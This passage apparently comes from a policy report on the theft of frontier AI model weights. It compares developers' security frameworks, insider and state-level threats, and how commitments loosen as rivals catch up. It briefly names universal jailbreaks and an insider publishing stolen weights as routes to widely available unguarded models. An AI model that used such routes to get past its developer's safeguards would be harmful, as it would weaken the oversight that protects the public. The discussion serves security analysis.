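A simple calculation suggests that both sides of this dispute are partly right. Anthropic defines a doubling of progress with an example in which a year normally brings three times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Suppose that a research model doubles the pace at which the developer's methods improve, so they become nine times as efficient in a year, and that a rival country's compute grows only 1.5-fold.

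| | Growth in compute | Gain from better methods | Total gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with the research model | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Rival without it | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Rival that steals it | 1.5 | 9 | 13.5 |

In a year, the developer pulls ahead by a factor of six without the theft and by a factor of two with it. The stolen model helps the rival a great deal, but the rival still falls behind. The calculation also assumes that the rival's methods improve ninefold, which is probably too high, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. To overtake the developer, as Banerjee imagines, the rival would need some advantage of its own, or the developer would have to slow down.

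Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat states and terrorists as different problems in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how the United States should handle advanced AI. They would keep chips and weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Between great powers they rely on deterrence, in which a state that tried to dominate the others with AI should expect them to sabotage its project. Sabotage is at least possible against a known data centre running a stolen research model, but it would not help once thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

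### Which thieves the developers plan for

The leading American developers each publish a framework that ties protections to what their models can do.

| Developer | Which thieves, or how much security | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Small teams, if a model helps make known chemical or biological weapons; well-resourced groups, if it helps make new ones; top states, if it automates research | It recommends these standards to the whole industry but won't promise to meet them alone |
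| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strong safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development for a "Critical" one | It may loosen its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | RAND's second security level for the first biology and hacking thresholds, rising to the fourth for automated AI research | It says the benefit to society depends on others doing the same |

RAND's fourth security level is meant to withstand most hacking by capable states. Anthropic considers roughly that level necessary both for models that can replace scarce weapons experts and for models that automate research. Anthropic's current protections are weaker and do not cover state attackers, sophisticated insiders, or about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request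 temporary access.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was leaving these insiders out because the weapons risk it was worried about required many people to have an unguarded model. This was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. Anthropic also said that few employees could steal the weights.

This reasoning works for an insider who keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but not for one who publishes them, because then large numbers of people have an unguarded model. Anthropic considered publication in its February 2026 report and called it unlikely, partly because the attacker would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic "becoming aware and taking action to shut it down". A developer would probably notice and could get a hosted service closed, but it is hard to see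 how it could stop people from sharing the file among themselves. The theft that could spread the model most widely would therefore be by the kind of insider Anthropic's security isn't designed to stop.

Defenses against state thieves may not be ready in time. Anthropic aims to broadly improve its security by July 2027, some months after the date when it thinks its models might be able to automate research. It says it expects to have met most of its goals by then, and it has been building prototypes of isolated systems. In May, though, it doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

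### What happens when rivals catch up

Once a freely available model is as dangerous as a closed one, protecting the closed one from theft prevents less harm. The frameworks differ in how they handle this.

In its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach and its own finding that Astra might have reached the critical threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some of OpenAI's security duties no longer depend on that framework alone. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, describes how the company will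 protect its models from cyberattack to meet the European Union's code for AI developers.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, whatever other companies did, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main reason was that less careful companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

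If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

In practice, Mythos 5's developer has not relaxed its restrictions every time an open model caught up. It still limited Mythos 5 to invited organisations after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is equally capable according to ai.rud.is. Z.ai's own hacking scores don't support that claim, but the gap was much smaller than with earlier open models.

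One of Anthropic's remaining promises could make theft more harmful. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it says it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it found out that a rival laboratory had stolen the model, it would presumably no longer have that lead or be committed to waiting.
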